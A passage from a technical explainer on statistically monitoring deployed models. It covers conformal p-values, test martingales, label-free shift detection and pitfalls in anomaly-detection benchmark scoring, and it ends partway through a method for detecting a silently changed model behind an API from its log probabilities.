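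The bank can't use all 5,000 runs for the ranking, because runs that the algorithm has learned from tend to look more normal than new ones. If it uses half for learning, as Bates and colleagues do, 2,500 remain. The lowest possible p-value is then about 0.0004, and using that as the alarm threshold would give about four false alarms a day.

These rates are averages over all the baselines the bank might have collected, so the rate for its own baseline may be higher. With 999 runs and a threshold of 0.001, the alarm goes off whenever a new run scores above every run in the baseline. If the baseline contains none of the longer normal runs, normal runs will set off the alarm too often. The chance that the actual false alarm rate exceeds *x* is (1 − *x*)⁹⁹⁹, so about one baseline in seven leads to more than 20 false alarms a day instead of ten. Bates and colleagues construct stricter p-values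 that are valid for a chosen share of baselines, such as 90%, but these sometimes catch fewer anomalies.

### Controlling the share of false alarms

Ten false alarms a day would be tolerable if 90 real ones came with them. The *false discovery rate* is the expected share of flagged runs that are normal. The usual way to limit it is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which works on a batch, such as one day's *m* runs. The bank chooses a limit α, sorts the day's p-values from smallest to largest, and finds the largest *k* for which the *k*th p-value is at most *k*α/*m*. It then flags the first *k* runs. The threshold is looser when more runs look odd.

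Conformal p-values all depend on the same baseline, so they are not independent, which can invalidate a procedure of this kind. Bates and colleagues proved that Benjamini-Hochberg still keeps the false discovery rate at or below the chosen level, again on average over baselines.

The floor on p-values still limits this procedure, however. With α = 10% and 10,000 runs a day, flagging a single run requires a p-value of 0.00001 or less, and so at least 99,999 baseline runs. With 999 baseline runs, the lowest possible p-value is 0.001, and the procedure flags nothing unless at least 100 runs in one day have that p-value. About ten normal runs will have it by chance, so the procedure would flag runs only if there were also about 90 anomalous runs that day, all more extreme than every baseline run. If one run in 10,000 is anomalous, the bank will have about one anomaly a day, and the procedure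 will miss it, though it will also avoid the ten daily false alarms.

The bank can use a smaller baseline if it tests fewer runs. If only 100 runs a day can move money and the bank tests only those, a run needs a p-value of 0.001 or lower to be flagged. A baseline of 999 runs that can move money is then enough.

### What a clean record proves

The 5,000 runs without a confirmed incident also limit how common incidents can be. If a share *r* of runs goes wrong, the chance that *n* independent runs all go right is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *r* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. So if no event has occurred in *n* runs, 3/*n* is a 95% upper bound on the event rate, a result known as the *rule of three*.

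The bank's bound is 3/5,000, or 0.06%. At 10,000 runs a day, its clean record is compatible with up to six incidents a day. The bank would need 30,000 clean runs to rule out more than one a day.

Only runs in which someone would have noticed an incident count towards *n*. If the bank's reviewers have read 300 of the 5,000 transcripts, *n* is 300 and the bound is 1%. If they would recognise only half of the incidents they read, the bound rises to 2%. By the same rule, an operator who wants to show that a signal fires less than once in 100,000 requests needs 300,000 requests in which it never fires.

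| Normal runs in the baseline | Lowest p-value | Daily false alarms at that threshold, with 10,000 runs | Upper bound on the incident rate, if reviewers checked every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0.05 | 500 | about 15% |
| 99 | 0.01 | 100 | 3% |
| 999 | 0.001 | 10 | 0.3% |
| 9,999 | 0.0001 | 1 | 0.03% |

### Betting against normality

A lasting change affects many runs, so a detector can combine p-values that would be too weak on their own. Fisher's combination test, a classical method, does this by adding up their logarithms. It fails with a fixed baseline because an unrepresentative baseline distorts every p-value in the same direction. Bates and colleagues calculated that with a large baseline and three times as many new runs, a test designed for a 5% false alarm rate has a rate of 20.5%.

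A *test martingale* combines the evidence safely. The bank adds each run to the baseline after scoring it. If it also breaks ties at random, the p-values of normal runs are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. The martingale is the wealth of an imagined bettor who starts with 1 and bets before each run that its p-value will be small. In the monitoring framework of *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025), one of the bets multiplies her wealth by 1.5 − *p*. A p-value of 0.05 multiplies it by 1.45, and a p-value of 0.9 by 0.6. Under normal behaviour the average multiplier is 1, so she can't expect to make money. If her wealth grows large anyway, the behaviour has probably changed. According to *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026), Vovk and colleagues first tested exchangeability with martingales of this type in 2003.

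If behaviour is normal, the chance that her wealth ever reaches *c* is at most 1/*c*. This is *Ville's inequality*, from 1939. To see why it holds, suppose she stops playing as soon as she has 100. Her average final wealth still can't exceed the 1 she started with, so she can reach 100 in at most one case out of 100. An alarm set at a wealth of 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever going off when behaviour is normal, however long the monitoring lasts.

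The bank may therefore check after every run. An ordinary test is valid for one check at a sample size fixed in advance, and each extra check adds another chance of a false alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated repeated checks with a standard 90% bound that they recomputed as up to 1,000 observations came in. Its false alarm rate soon rose above the intended 10%, while a bound derived from betting stayed below it. Dividing the 10% among the checks restores the ordinary test's guarantee but makes real changes much harder to detect.

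Betting works even with a very short baseline. Suppose the bank has 19 normal runs, and then a fault makes every later run score above all of them. No single p-value can be strong evidence, but a bettor who multiplies her money by 1.5 − *p* after each run has 100 times her starting stake after about 15 faulty runs. Her gain per run shrinks because the faulty runs join the baseline. By the fifteenth, 14 of the 33 baseline runs are faulty. With a baseline this short, runs with a fainter fault could stop standing out before she gets near 100.

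### Two promises about false alarms

Ville's inequality limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, whereas CUSUM's threshold sets the mean time between false alarms. The test martingale's guarantee is much stronger, but the test takes longer to detect a change. The bettor's wealth tends to shrink while behaviour is normal, just as a CUSUM would drift downward without its floor at zero, and she must win back those losses before an alarm can be raised. With the multiplier 1.5 − *p*, a hundred normal runs typically reduce her wealth by a factor of about 90.

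The bettor can limit the damage by keeping money in reserve for later bets. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) shows that the delay then typically grows with the logarithm of the time before the change, so it still has no upper limit. The alarm takes longer for an agent that fails after two years of good behaviour than for one that fails in its first week.

Their *e-detector* connects the two kinds of promise. A new bettor with a wealth of 1 joins at every observation, and the operator raises an alarm when the bettors' combined wealth reaches a threshold, say 10,000. After *n* observations, the bettors have brought in *n* units. Under normal behaviour they can't expect to increase this, so their combined wealth averages at most *n*. The average run length, which is the average number of observations before a false alarm, is therefore at least 10,000. A long quiet period no longer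 slows the alarm, because a new bettor always joins close to the change point with her wealth intact.

If each bettor multiplies her wealth by the likelihood ratio and the operator watches only the richest bettor, the e-detector is CUSUM. But the bets don't require known distributions or even independent observations. Shin and colleagues, for example, monitored the points difference in the Cleveland Cavaliers' basketball games. They assumed only that it never exceeded 80 and that it averaged −1 or less before any improvement. Their detector, with an average run length of at least 1,000 games, found an improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had rejoined the team.

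Prinster and colleagues measured the difference in delay on three public datasets. With at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, their detector needed 116, 190 and 173 observations on average to find a change. With an average run length of 20,000, it needed 102, 156 and 143. For the bank, a run length of 20,000 could mean a false alarm every two days, so the stronger guarantee seems worth the 14 to 34 extra observations. The extra delay would be longer if the change came later.

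### Tracking errors with few true answers or none

An alarm about odd scores doesn't reveal whether the system is making more mistakes. Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore test directly for a harmful rise in the error rate. Their method has three steps:

1. From a sample of cases with known answers, compute an upper bound on the model's normal error rate.
2. During deployment, compute a lower bound on its average error rate so far, using a *confidence sequence*, a series of bounds that all hold at once with a stated probability.
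3. Raise an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a tolerance.

The method keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen limit. It assumes independent cases and an error measure with a known maximum, but allows the distribution to drift. It also requires true answers for the deployed cases, although these can arrive late. The method was tested on images of handwritten digits, distorted in several ways, to detect a ten-point rise in the error rate. Only moving the digit within the image was consistently harmful, though this is arguably the mildest distortion to a human eye.

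A short baseline makes the first step less precise. At 95% confidence, the simplest upper bound (Hoeffding's inequality) is 12 percentage points above the observed error rate with 100 checked cases and about 4 points above it with 1,000. Bounds that adapt to the variance are tighter. In one of Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulations, such a bound was about 2.5 points above the observed rate with 1,000 cases.

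Averaging over the whole deployment also delays alarms. Suppose the invoice company has checked 3,000 invoices at an error rate of 1%, and the rate then jumps to 6%. With a tolerance of two percentage points, the average doesn't pass 3% until the company has checked another 2,000. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at every observation, as an e-detector does, and accepting a guarantee on the average run length instead.

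Often nobody knows the true answers in time. For example, it may take years to find out whether a borrower will repay a loan. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, train a second model to predict from the input how large the first model's error will be. They use old cases with known answers to choose a cutoff above which most predictions of a large error are correct. In deployment, they track the share of cases whose predicted error is above the cutoff. Their limit on false alarms depends on the assumption that wrongly flagged cases do not become more common, on average, than they were in the old data.

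In tests on four tabular datasets, the second model predicted the size of errors poorly, explaining between 10% and 26% of the variation. The detector still caught 83% of harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. Averaging the predicted errors caught 67%, with 41% of alarms false. On US census data covering other states and later years, the detector caught 48% of harmful shifts, with about 2% of alarms false.

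These results concern changes in the inputs. The second model uses only the input, so if the invoice company's provider swaps the first model while the invoices stay the same, the second model's predictions won't change and there will be no alarm. Amoukou and colleagues note that other quantities that correlate with error, such as the first model's confidence, could replace the second model. A swap might affect those quantities.

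A few true answers make the assumption about wrongly flagged cases unnecessary. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) have another model supply answers for many cases and obtain true answers for a few. They estimate the error rate from the supplied answers, then correct that estimate by the average discrepancy on the cases with both kinds of answer. The corrected estimate is right on average however bad the supplied answers are, provided each round includes at least one true answer and the cases with true answers are a random sample. More accurate supplied answers reduce the estimate's random variation.

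One test of this method used a small language model that answered exam-style questions, with questions it could not answer mixed in from step 200. The average error rate passed the permitted level at step 280. The alarm came at about step 530 with true answers alone, about step 500 with supplied answers added, and about step 450 when GPT-4.1 supplied those answers. In a separate test on images, a method that used no true answers never raised an alarm. The gain from supplied answers is therefore modest, and the true answers remain essential. The paper's default setting also allows a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm, which many operators would find too high.

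Podkopaev and Ramdas's guarantee covers one fixed model, but operators keep changing their models. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) addresses this for systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. It tests the single claim that every version used during the deployment keeps its miss rate within an agreed limit.

### When ordinary drift breaks exchangeability

Conformal p-values and the martingales built on them assume exchangeability, and users' requests often violate it. Invoices get longer at the end of the year, weekend customers ask different questions, and a new supplier sends 200 invoices in one afternoon. In each case the order of the records carries information, so a martingale can raise an alarm over harmless drift, as CUSUM can.

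Prinster and colleagues demonstrated the problem on US medical spending data. After the 500th test case, they changed the mix of people in a way that made prediction easier. The model's prediction intervals contained the true value more often than before, yet the ordinary conformal martingale raised an alarm.

Their solution is to weight the baseline. Suppose Spanish invoices rise from 10% to 30% of the invoice company's traffic. Each Spanish invoice in the baseline then counts three times, and every other invoice counts about 0.78 times (0.7/0.9). The weighted p-value is the weighted share of scores at least as extreme as the new one, with the new invoice included. In practice, a classifier learns the weights by comparing recent inputs with the baseline. On the medical data, the weighted martingale raised no alarm. On deliberately brightened images, it raised no alarm for mild changes but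 did for the most severe one.

The weights correct only for changes in the mix of inputs, and only for kinds of input that appear in the baseline. If the baseline contains no Spanish invoices, weighting can't correct for their arrival. Weighting also raises the lowest possible p-value. With 999 baseline invoices, 100 of themSpanish, a new Spanish invoice can't get a p-value below about 0.003, three times the unweighted limit. The weights also don't help with bursts, because the method still assumes that cases are independent. A correction to *WATCH* limited its general theory to shifts that may depend on which observations came before, but not on their order.

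The weighted martingale is meant to raise an alarm when the relation between inputs and correct answers changes. It detected such changes more than three times as fast as Podkopaev and Ramdas's test, with a comparable limit on false alarms. Both methods need the correct answers. Prinster and colleagues also run a second martingale that needs only the inputs. If the weighted martingale raises an alarm while the input martingale stays low, the inputs probably haven't changed, and the fault lies in how the model handles them.

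Exchangeability can also fail so badly that the alarm is useless. In *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, Han and Qu (2026) used a conformal martingale to decide when to update a component that corrected a model's forecasts on five data streams. The martingale kept raising alarms, and they traced the cause to the scores, not to how they had built the martingale. They argue that the assumption is hardest to meet when observations depend on each other or when the monitor's alarms change the system that produces the scores. *The Premise Is the Problem* also questions the assumption for systems with this kind of feedback.

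Han and Qu recommend checking how such a monitor behaves when there is nothing to detect. The bank could run its detector over an old, quiet log twice, once in the original order and once after shuffling. Shuffling makes the runs exchangeable, so frequent alarms on the shuffled log would point to a mistake in the detector. Frequent alarms only in the original order would point to drift, bursts or an incident that nobody noticed. The check is more informative with a longer log. At 10,000 runs a day, the bank's 5,000 runs would cover only half a day, which is too short to include a weekend or the end of a month.

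## How detectors are scored when known anomalies are few

Running a detector on a log without anomalies shows how often it raises false alarms. Measuring what it misses requires records that contain known anomalies, and many operators have only a handful. With so few, the scoring method can determine which detector looks best.

The usual scores are precision, recall and F1. *Precision* is the share of flagged points that are anomalous. *Recall* is the share of anomalous points that the detector flags. *F1* combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is high only when both are high.

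In a time series, a point is one reading, such as the number of errors in a five-minute interval. An anomaly usually covers many consecutive points, and F1 counts each one separately. If a detector raises an alarm two minutes into a two-hour outage and then raises no more, the operator has enough warning, but recall for that outage is close to zero.

### Point adjustment

In 2018, Xu and colleagues introduced a correction called *point adjustment*. If a detector flags any point in an anomalous stretch, the scorer counts every point in that stretch as flagged. The rationale, according to *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022), is that an alarm anywhere in the stretch might be enough for a timely reaction. In the paper's small worked example, the correction raises F1 from 0.32 to 0.85.

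Point adjustment also rewards flags placed at random. In a record of 10,000 points with five anomalous stretches of 100 points each, a detector that flags 5% of points by chance flags about 25 of the 500 anomalous points and 475 of the 9,500 normal ones. Before adjustment, its precision, recall and F1 are all 0.05.

With point adjustment, all 100 points in a stretch count as found if at least one is flagged. The chance that none is flagged is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%, so about 497 of the 500 anomalous points count as found. Recall rises to 0.99, precision to 497/(497 + 475) = 0.51, and F1 to about 0.68.

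A detector that flags only 2% of points at random does even better, with an adjusted F1 of about 0.77. A detector that flags three of the five stretches completely and never raises a false alarm has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.6, so its F1 is 0.75 and it ranks below the random one. Longer anomalies make the distortion worse. If the 500 anomalous points form a single stretch, flagging 1% of points at random gives an adjusted F1 of about 0.91.

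Kim, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, showed that a random score could look as good as a leading method under point adjustment, which most studies applied before reporting F1. *Self-Supervised Time-Series Anomaly Detection Using Learnable Data Augmentation* (2024) reports, in summarising their result, that random scores had the highest adjusted F1 on most of the benchmark datasets and the lowest F1 without adjustment. Kim and colleagues also found that an untrained model performed about as well as existing methods without point adjustment, so the adjusted scores had hidden how little the more complicated methods added.

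### Replacements for point adjustment

Kim and colleagues proposed a stricter version, PA%K, which credits a whole stretch only if the detector flags more than K% of it. With K at 20, random flags on 5% of points would almost never meet that threshold, and F1 in the example above would fall back to about 0.05. But PA%K also gives no credit to a detector that raises one prompt alarm per incident, which point adjustment was meant to reward.

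Other replacements compare whole stretches or use no threshold. *Affiliation* scores give credit for flags that are close in time to an anomaly. *Volume Under the Surface* (Paparrizos, Boniol and colleagues, 2022) extends AUC to anomalies that cover a range of points, with a buffer around each anomaly so that near misses get partial credit. One version builds on AUC as defined earlier, also called AUC-ROC. The other builds on *PR-AUC*, the area under the curve that plots precision against recall as the threshold moves. A detector that guesses has a PR-AUC roughly equal to the share of points that are anomalous, rather than 0.5.

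In *Did We Actually Fix It?*, Lyu (2026) tested whether detectors with no skill could still score well on these replacement metrics. For each series in six benchmarks, Lyu took the best score among six real detectors and checked whether a random detector could reach 90% of it. In the largest benchmark, a single random run reached that threshold on 11% of series for affiliation F1, 4% to 5% for metrics based on AUC-ROC, and about 2% for those based on PR-AUC. By this measure, the replacement metrics had fixed the original problem.

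The metrics were less reliable when Lyu ran random detectors many times and kept the best result for each series. With three attempts, affiliation F1 reached the 90% mark on a quarter of series. With 41 attempts, affiliation F1 reached it on 98% of series, AUC-ROC on 60%, and PR-AUC on 8%. Lyu explains that each series in this benchmark contains one short anomaly, which acts as a single observation. A meaningless score that drifts slowly may happen to be high throughout that anomaly, so its AUC-ROC can be far above 0.5. PR-AUC stays near its floor because precision remains poor when only about 0.3% of points are anomalous.

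Many engineers try several random seeds or settings and report only the best result, which can inflate the score. If ten detectors each have a 50% chance of finding any one of 19 anomalies, and their successes are independent, the best of the ten will find about 13 on average. The real gain is usually smaller because variants of the same detector tend to find the same anomalies. Readers still can't judge a reported score without knowing how many attempts preceded it.

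### Flaws in the benchmarks

A sound score can't make up for bad test data. In *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, Wu and Keogh (2020) examined a handful of popular benchmarks from Yahoo, Numenta, NASA and others. They judged most of the individual series to be flawed and concluded that much of the field's recent progress might be an illusion. They offered a replacement, the UCR Anomaly Archive, which has 250 series with one anomaly each. Lyu's percentages above are from this benchmark.

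The UCR archive's design has also drawn criticism. TSB-AD, a benchmark that Liu and Paparrizos published in 2024, corrects labels and places anomalies more realistically. *PaAno* (2026), which adopts TSB-AD, lists the faults in older datasets that the benchmark addresses. In some datasets, points labelled as anomalous are indistinguishable from normal ones. Others allow only one anomaly per series, or put it at the end. Every series in the UCR archive contains exactly one anomaly by design, so a detector whose designer knows this only has to pick the oddest moment. But on most days nothing is wrong at the invoice company, so it needs to know whether there is any anomaly today.

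TSB-AD's main score is the PR-AUC version of the measure by Paparrizos and colleagues, which Lyu's results support. Better data and scores have not settled which methods perform best, and *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* attributes this largely to flawed evaluation. Simple methods therefore remain serious candidates, and an operator with little data has good reason to start with one.

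### Scores that reward early alarms

F1 doesn't account for speed, so an alarm in the first minute of an outage counts the same as one in the last. The Numenta Anomaly Benchmark (NAB), from 2015, introduced a score that does. Each anomaly has a labelled window, and the first alarm inside it earns credit that falls from about 1 at the start to almost nothing at the end. Further alarms in the same window don't count. *ClouDens* (Doan, Islam and colleagues, 2026), a study of cloud monitoring, used a standard weighting in which the penalty is 1 for a missed anomaly and 0.11 for a false alarm, so one miss is as bad as about nine false alarms. A second weighting doubles the penalty for a miss. On the final scale, a detector that never raises an alarm scores 0 and a perfect one scores 100.

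A detector can score above zero without looking at any data if the windows are wide. If labelled windows of equal length cover 10% of a record and a detector raises an alarm once per window length, it finds every anomaly but raises nine false alarms for each one, which subtract 0.99 from its score. Not missing the anomaly is worth 1, and the alarm earns some credit as well, so the total is above zero. If windows cover only 1% of the record, each anomaly found comes with 99 false alarms, which subtract about 10.9, and the detector no longer scores above zero.

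Whoever draws the windows therefore influences the result. Islam and Miranskyy (2026), in *Benchmarking Anomaly Detection Across Heterogeneous Cloud Telemetry Datasets*, note that results on NAB are very sensitive to the windows and to the alarm threshold. Lyu (2025), in *A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection*, found that the NAB score offers only limited resistance to random scoring.

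*Range-based* precision and recall compare flagged stretches with anomalous stretches. They can give more weight to overlap near the start of an anomaly, which rewards early alarms. Precision is usually averaged over flagged stretches regardless of their length, so a detector can score higher by merging its false alarms. For example, five short correct flags and one false alarm lasting 3,000 points give a precision of five sixths.

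*Evaluation Strategy of Time-series Anomaly Detection with Decay Function* (2023) keeps point adjustment but reduces the credit for late alarms. It compares a fast rate of decay with a slow one to see how quickly a detector finds anomalies. But a detector that flags points at random can also raise early alarms if it flags often enough. In the example with flags on 5% of points, the first flag comes about 20 points into a stretch of 100. Rewarding speed therefore helps only if the score also penalizes false alarms enough.

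Mean detection delay at a fixed false alarm rate is the measure closest to change-point theory. The operator decides how many false alarms are tolerable, sets each detector's threshold to match, and compares delays. The average can mislead if it leaves out anomalies that a detector never finds. Suppose one detector finds two of five anomalies after three minutes each, and another finds all five after 3, 3, 40, 50 and 60 minutes. The first has a mean delay of 3 minutes and the second about 31, although the second is just as fast on the easy anomalies and also finds the hard ones. Measuring the share of all anomalies found within a stated time avoids this problem. Both detectors find 40% within 15 minutes, but within an hour the second has found all of them and the first still only 40%.

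Matching the false alarm rates also takes many normal readings. By the rule of three, confirming a rate below one in 10,000 takes at least 30,000 of them.

### Ranking detectors on 19 anomalies

Doan and colleagues trained their detector on five weeks of records from the IBM Cloud Console, the interface customers use to manage IBM's cloud services. They tested it on the next three months of records, which contained only 19 labelled anomalies on which to base a comparison. Nine of the labels came from staff messages, seven from test logs and three from an issue tracker.

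The detector predicts the next reading of each series from recent readings and raises an alarm when its predictions are unusually far off. Doan and colleagues looked only at failed requests, which have codes in the 400s ("4xx") for request errors and the 500s ("5xx") for server errors. For each group, they used the number of failures and the average, minimum and maximum response times, which gave eight subsets of the data. Each subset had thousands of series for different services and locations. They also combined subsets, raising an alarm whenever any one of them triggered it.

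The table gives results for one way of turning prediction errors into alarms. The score is NAB's, with the penalty for misses doubled. The 95% intervals are exact binomial intervals calculated from the published counts.

| Data used | Anomalies found | Share found, 95% interval | False alarms in 92 days | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5xx counts | 7 of 19 | 16% to 62% | 37 | 26.2 |
| 4xx and 5xx counts | 10 of 19 | 29% to 76% | 153 | 22.3 |
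| 4xx averages; 5xx averages, counts and minimums | 10 of 19 | 29% to 76% | 225 | 7.1 |
| All eight subsets | 13 of 19 | 43% to 87% | 402 | −10.1 |

The pair of count subsets scored best among the combinations. It found 53% of the 19 anomalies, with an interval of 29% to 76%. Even this range is optimistic, because it assumes that the anomalies are independent and typical of future ones. Doan and colleagues would have needed roughly 100 anomalies to narrow the interval to about ten percentage points either side.

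When two detectors are tested on the same anomalies, one may be better even if their intervals overlap. A fairer test counts only the anomalies that one detector found and the other missed. Doan and colleagues compared their detector with a simpler forecasting model on the 5xx counts. Theirs found seven anomalies, including all four that the simpler model found, which leaves three to count. If the two detectors were equally good, there would be a 25% chance that the same one found all three. The chance of one detector finding them all would fall below 5% only if there were at least six such anomalies. The new detector may well be better, but its much higher score (26.2 against 11.0) makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

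The evidence on which data are useful is somewhat clearer. Counts of failed requests had the highest scores and are among the easiest signals to log. No subset was enough on its own. With a different way of turning errors into alarms, maximum response times for 5xx failures revealed two anomalies that the other subsets missed. But adding subsets also added many false alarms. Using both kinds of count instead of 5xx counts alone caught three more anomalies and raised 116 more false alarms, or about 39 per extra anomaly. Using all eight subsets caught another three anomalies at about 83 false alarms each, and the score fell below that of a detector that never raises an alarm.

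Whether the extra anomalies justify the extra false alarms depends on how much harm a missed anomaly does, which no benchmark can determine. An operator who would accept 50 false alarms to find one more outage should prefer both kinds of count to 5xx counts alone, despite the lower score. Some of the false alarms may also have been real problems that nobody recorded, and Doan and colleagues acknowledge that incomplete labels could have affected their results.

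### Tests that are easier than deployment

Many studies choose the alarm threshold after seeing the test anomalies, often by trying a range of thresholds and reporting the highest F1. An operator can't do this for incidents that haven't happened yet. Islam and Miranskyy write that most evaluations either tune their settings on test data or assume that normal behaviour stays the same. When they set thresholds from training data only, scores on the IBM records were often close to zero or negative. They attribute many of these low scores to unstable thresholds rather than to a failure to detect anomalies.

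Researchers also inject artificial anomalies when real ones are scarce. They then know exactly when each fault began and can measure the delay before detection. But injected faults tend to be more regular than real ones, as Islam and Miranskyy note of Exathlon, a dataset of computing jobs with six types of injected fault. A fault that always begins abruptly and lasts five minutes is easier to recognise than a slow decline over a week.

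A ranking of detectors on one set of faults may not hold on another. In *Evaluation Methodology for Network Anomaly Detection*, Anjum (2026) injected 40 fault scenarios, ten times each, into two small cloud systems and compared eight detectors. The best one had an AUC-ROC of 0.96 on one signal type, but between 0.33 and 0.52, no better than guessing, on a benchmark that another team had collected. A classical method based on how easily a point can be isolated from the rest did best on that benchmark, with an AUC-ROC of up to 0.95. The comparison doesn't show which faults were more realistic.

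To test whether a detector works on types of anomaly that its designer has never seen, evaluators usually leave out one type at a time. The designer might tune a detector on slow responses, failed requests and processor overload, test it on memory exhaustion, and then repeat with a different type left out. Splitting the readings at random is much too lenient, because neighbouring readings from the same fault end up in both the training and the test data. Detectors that read agents' tool calls need the same precaution. Results for each type are useful even without such a test. In Doan and colleagues' study, the 5xx counts revealed six of the nine anomalies from staff messages but none of the seven from test logs, a difference hidden by the overall figure of 7 in 19.

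Test sets often contain far more anomalies than real traffic. A detector that flags everything has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share of anomalous readings, *p*, so its F1 is 2*p*/(1 + *p*). That is 0.57 if 40% of readings are anomalous and about 0.10 if 5% are. In Anjum's experiment, three detectors had an F1 of 0.582, the same as flagging everything would have given. Their AUC-ROC was about 0.2, because they usually scored anomalous readings as more normal than normal ones. Even the best detector's F1 dropped from 0.906 to 0.670 when Anjum recalculated it for data with 5% anomalies. At one anomaly in 10,000, most detectors would have very low precision.

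### A protocol for scarce data

Anjum's paper is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. It is one person's proposal and draws heavily on Anjum's own experiment, which did not meet all of the proposal's requirements; for example, it did not record detection delays. Still, the proposal addresses a real gap. An earlier IETF working document on detecting network disruptions reported 20 disruptions and 52 false alarms from a running system but had no method for judging whether that was a good result.

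The following steps adapt the draft for operators that, like the invoice company, have few known anomalies. The draft does not require the intervals in step 6 or the paired comparison in step 7, but both are necessary when there are so few anomalies to count.

1. **Write down the anomalies first.** Before running any detector, record when each known anomaly began and ended and which signals could have shown it. Decide how to treat recovery periods, when the fault is over but behaviour is not yet normal. Anjum recommends leaving them out of the main results.

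2. **Keep whole incidents together.** Never put readings from one incident into both the tuning data and the test data. If there are fewer than about ten incidents, it is probably best to save them all for testing and to tune the detector on normal data.

3. **Set the threshold from normal data.** For instance, choose the level that 99.9% of normal readings stay below. If known anomalies influenced the choice, report that.

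4. **Count the attempts.** Report how many settings and random seeds were tried, and give the results of all of them or of one chosen in advance. Repeat the main comparison with shorter and longer intervals between readings. In a small side test of Anjum's, one detector had an AUC-ROC of 0.92 with 30-second intervals but only 0.51 with 10 seconds and 0.55 with 60.

5. **Replay the same records through every detector.** Include a detector that flags everything, one that flags at random, and a simple limit on the error count. A complicated detector that can't beat the simple limit isn't worth running.

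6. **Report incidents and readings separately.** For incidents, give the number found, the 95% interval and the delay for each one. If the invoice company has eight known incidents and its detector finds six, the interval is 35% to 97%. Even eight out of eight would leave a lower limit of 63%. For individual readings, give precision, recall, AUC-ROC and PR-AUC without point adjustment, together with the share of anomalous readings in the test set. Then recalculate precision for the share expected in real traffic.

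7. **Compare detectors incident by incident.** List the incidents that only one of them found. If there are fewer than six, treat the ranking as unproven and choose on cost, simplicity or the number of false alarms.

8. **Add injected faults, but report them separately.** Vary their strength. The invoice company could corrupt the totals in 1%, 3% and 10% of stored replies and find the weakest fault that the detector catches reliably. If possible, also test on records that another team collected.

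Anjum prefers AUC-ROC for ranking detectors, while Lyu prefers PR-AUC. AUC-ROC allows comparisons between test sets with different shares of anomalies. PR-AUC better reflects the burden of false alarms and is harder to inflate by choosing the best of many runs. Reporting both takes no extra work, but neither will be precise with only five or ten incidents.

Step 1 matters particularly when the operator has few signals. A token count can't reveal a wrong total if the output is of normal length. If the company labels that incident as anomalous for every signal, the token counter's miss lowers its recall, which correctly reflects that the signal can't reveal this type of fault. If the company labels only the signals in which the incident was visible, the miss doesn't count, and the score measures how well the detector finds anomalies that are visible in its signal. Anjum accepts either method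 but requires evaluators to say which one they used, because the results are not comparable.

*Evaluation Methodology for Machine-Learning-Based Network Anomaly Detection* (Anjum, 2026, August draft) also lists what to store so that others can repeat the test, including the signals on a common timeline, a clearly marked period of normal operation, the start and end of each fault, and a description of how the data were collected and processed. Data from normal operation are easy to neglect, and a short retention period may erase them before anyone confirms an incident.

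Results from live alarms can't replace this kind of replay. Staff check the alarms that a detector raises and learn which were false, but they learn of a missed anomaly only when a user reports it, so the known number of misses is a minimum. Anjum also argues that an alarm raised after a user's complaint is, in practice, a miss, since the complaint has already started the investigation. The operator should add each justified complaint to the set of known anomalies, recording both the time of the complaint and the start of the fault. When the set has grown, the operator should run both the old and the new version of the detector on all of it. Otherwise, a change in the score could come from the added incidents rather than from the detector.

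## Experiments: detecting a changed model from a few output tokens

Researchers can study changes to a model without waiting for incidents. They can take an *open-weight* model, whose learned numbers (its weights) are public, alter it by a known amount and check whether a detector picks up the change. Such experiments address a problem that the invoice company shares with outside auditors, which is how to tell from replies alone whether a model that someone else runs is still the same model.

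Providers change a model when they update software and hardware, retrain it to block misuse, or save money with a *quantized* version, which stores each weight with fewer bits. A fixed test prompt can reveal such changes even while the company's invoices are changing.

### Comparing whole replies

The earlier standard is Model Equality Testing, which Gao, Liang and Guestrin proposed in 2024. The auditor sends the same 25 prompts on two occasions, or to two endpoints, and collects several replies of up to 50 tokens to each. The similarity of two replies is the number of positions at which they have the same token. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, give the statistic as

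(average similarity within the first sample) + (average similarity within the second) − 2 × (average similarity between the samples).

If two old replies agree at 6 positions on average, two new replies also agree at 6, and an old and a new reply agree at 5, the statistic is 6 + 6 − 2 × 5 = 2. The statistic should be close to zero if the model hasn't changed.

A *permutation test* checks whether 2 is larger than expected by chance. The auditor pools all the replies, splits them at random into two groups many times, and recomputes the statistic for each split. The p-value is the share of random splits that give a statistic at least as large as the observed one.

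The method works with any endpoint that returns text, but it needs many replies to detect a small change. The auditor samples at *temperature* 1, a setting that lets the model choose quite freely among likely tokens, so even an unchanged model rarely gives the same 50 tokens twice. Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025), in *You've Changed*, compare features such as vocabulary and emotional tone across thousands of generated reviews, news stories and tweets. The model might change while they are collecting that much text, so they plan for samples that mix two models.

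### Tracking log probabilities

A log probability contains more information than the token that the model happened to pick. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, use this to reduce the test to one token of output:

1. Send the prompt "x" and request a single token. Record the log probabilities that the endpoint returns, usually for the 5 to 20 likeliest tokens.
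2. Do this *N* times for each of the two periods being compared.
3. If a token is missing from one reply's list, give it the lowest log probability in that list, since its true value can't be higher.
4. Average each token's log probability over the *N* replies in each period.
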